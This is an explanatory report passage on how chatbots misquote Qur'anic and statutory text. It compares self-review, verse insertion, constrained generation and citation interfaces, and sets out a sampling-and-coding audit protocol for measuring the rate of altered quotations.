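*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) gives an example of a model that detected an error but failed to correct it. Ziani trained Gemma 4 12B to judge answers about Islam and then choose the right answer from six options. The model correctly rejected an answer that named Anas ibn Malik as the last of the Prophet's companions to die, but then chose the option that named him.

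Self-review can still be useful. Ziani's test used answers from Fanar, an Arabic model. Fanar judged its own answers correctly 90.8% of the time, better than the four other untrained models in the comparison. But the test covered many kinds of factual error, and a changed letter in a verse may be much harder to notice than a wrong name. Developers could use self-review as an extra warning, but a quotation that passes still needs a lookup.

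### Having software supply the wording

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieves Qur'an verses from a database, much like the Malaysian tool that uses SQL. When a user asks for verse 2:275, a language model classifies the request, and a program reads the chapter and verse numbers, checks that the verse exists and returns the stored text. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an additional safeguard that finds Qur'anic text in generated answers and replaces it with the official verse.

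Insertion guarantees the wording only if no model rewrites the text afterwards. In Fanar-Sadiq, a model writing about religious law can request a verse but must then copy it into its own text. For requests about whole chapters, a language model may also format the database results if they are no longer than 8,000 characters. The replacement step may catch any resulting changes. In a simpler design, the model would write a placeholder containing the verse number, and the software would replace it with the official text at the end.

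The software can also insert the wrong passage. Fanar-Sadiq's classifier sent 90.1% of 705 real user requests to the right part of the system, so some requests for a verse could bypass the database lookup. Misspelled chapter names are another risk, because the program accepts any name that is close enough. "Al-Qadar", for example, is one letter away from both Al-Qadr (chapter 97) and Al-Qamar (chapter 54). Asking the user which chapter they want would be safer than guessing.

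Constrained generation lets the model write the quotation but limits its choice of tokens. The software stores the official passages as a branching tree, and at each step it blocks every token that would not continue one of them. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens:

new probability = original probability / total probability of all permitted tokens

If every stored version of a provision has "shall" at a certain point, the model cannot write "may" there. But when several passages share an opening, the model can still continue with the wrong one. After "O you who believe", for example, it could produce a genuine verse that the user did not request. The software can prevent this by looking up the reference first and permitting only that passage.

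Constraining the output format helps much less. Omayrah and colleagues also tried forcing a model to report each quotation and its position in a fixed data format. They point out that this ensures the right structure but does not stop the model from inventing the quotation.

A citation interface returns the location of each supporting passage in documents that the user or developer supplies, and software copies the words from there. Developers can number the sentences in advance so that the model chooses a number instead of counting characters. The model still writes the answer around the citation, so an altered version of a sentence could appear beside the exact source passage.

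| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion as the last step | The wording matches the stored text | The stored edition or the chosen passage is wrong |
| Constrained generation | The wording follows a stored passage | The model takes the wrong branch or stops early |
| Citation interface | The cited words occur in the supplied document | The document is out of date, or the answer misquotes it |
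| Replacement after generation | Each replacement is official text | The software misses a quotation or chooses the wrong replacement |

All four methods can produce a misleading excerpt. Verse 107:4 reads in full "So woe to those who pray", and only the next verse explains that it means people who are heedless of their prayers. Quoting verse 4 exactly and in full could therefore give readers the opposite of the intended message. In a statute, an exception may come in the next subsection. Software can reduce this risk by showing the neighbouring text, along with the edition and its date.

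### An audit protocol

Auditors should start by saving a dated, proofread copy of every reference edition and deciding which alternative editions and spellings to accept. For statutes, they also need the dates when each version was in force.

The next step is to choose passages at random from groups that differ in popularity and length. Auditors could estimate popularity from the number of times a passage appears in an open web collection or in court decisions. With three levels of popularity, two of length and 50 passages in each group, the audit would cover 300 passages. To estimate how often users encounter altered quotations, auditors can weight each group by its share of real requests:

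overall rate = sum of (share of requests × alteration rate) for all groups

Suppose a chatbot alters 2% of famous passages, 10% of moderately known ones and 40% of obscure ones. If these groups account for 80%, 15% and 5% of requests, it alters 5.1% of requested passages overall. A simple average of the three rates would be 17.3%. Auditors should publish the rate for each group alongside the overall rate.

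The prompts should include ordinary questions as well as requests for recitation. An auditor might ask for the exact text of section 14(2), then ask in a new conversation, "Can my landlord keep my deposit? Please quote the law." With an ordinary question, the chatbot chooses which passage to quote, so auditors have to group the quotations afterwards. They should also count answers with no quotation. Only some prompts should stress exact copying, since that instruction can change the result.

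Auditors should run each prompt several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Five runs of two prompts for each of the 300 passages would produce 3,000 answers. They should use the same app and settings as ordinary users, and record the date, the model version and whether web search was on. If they can also test the model without search or a quotation checker, they can see how much those tools help.

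Software can compare the answers with the reference texts. Two people should then independently code every difference using the four-field scheme. The results should list silent alterations separately from inventions, wrong passages, outdated versions and refusals.

If the product has a quotation checker, auditors should test it with planted errors. Ziani created 5,000 training examples by substituting, deleting or inserting words in Qur'an and Hadith quotations. A similar test set could include unmarked quotations, short phrases and words swapped between near-identical verses. It should also contain correct quotations, so that auditors can report how many of these the checker blocks as well as how many errors it misses.

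Auditors should publish the prompts, full outputs, reference texts and codes, as far as copyright allows, so that others can check the results. Later models could be trained on the published misquotations, so it would be sensible to label every error clearly and keep the outputs in a downloadable archive instead of on ordinary web pages. Auditors should also keep some test passages private, in case a developer fixes only the published ones.

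A provider can change a chatbot's model, instructions or search tool without changing the chatbot's name. Auditors could therefore run a small fixed test every month and repeat the full audit after each announced update. They should compare the results passage by passage, because an update that corrects ten passages but alters ten others leaves the overall error rate unchanged. Users who rely on the newly altered passages will need a warning.
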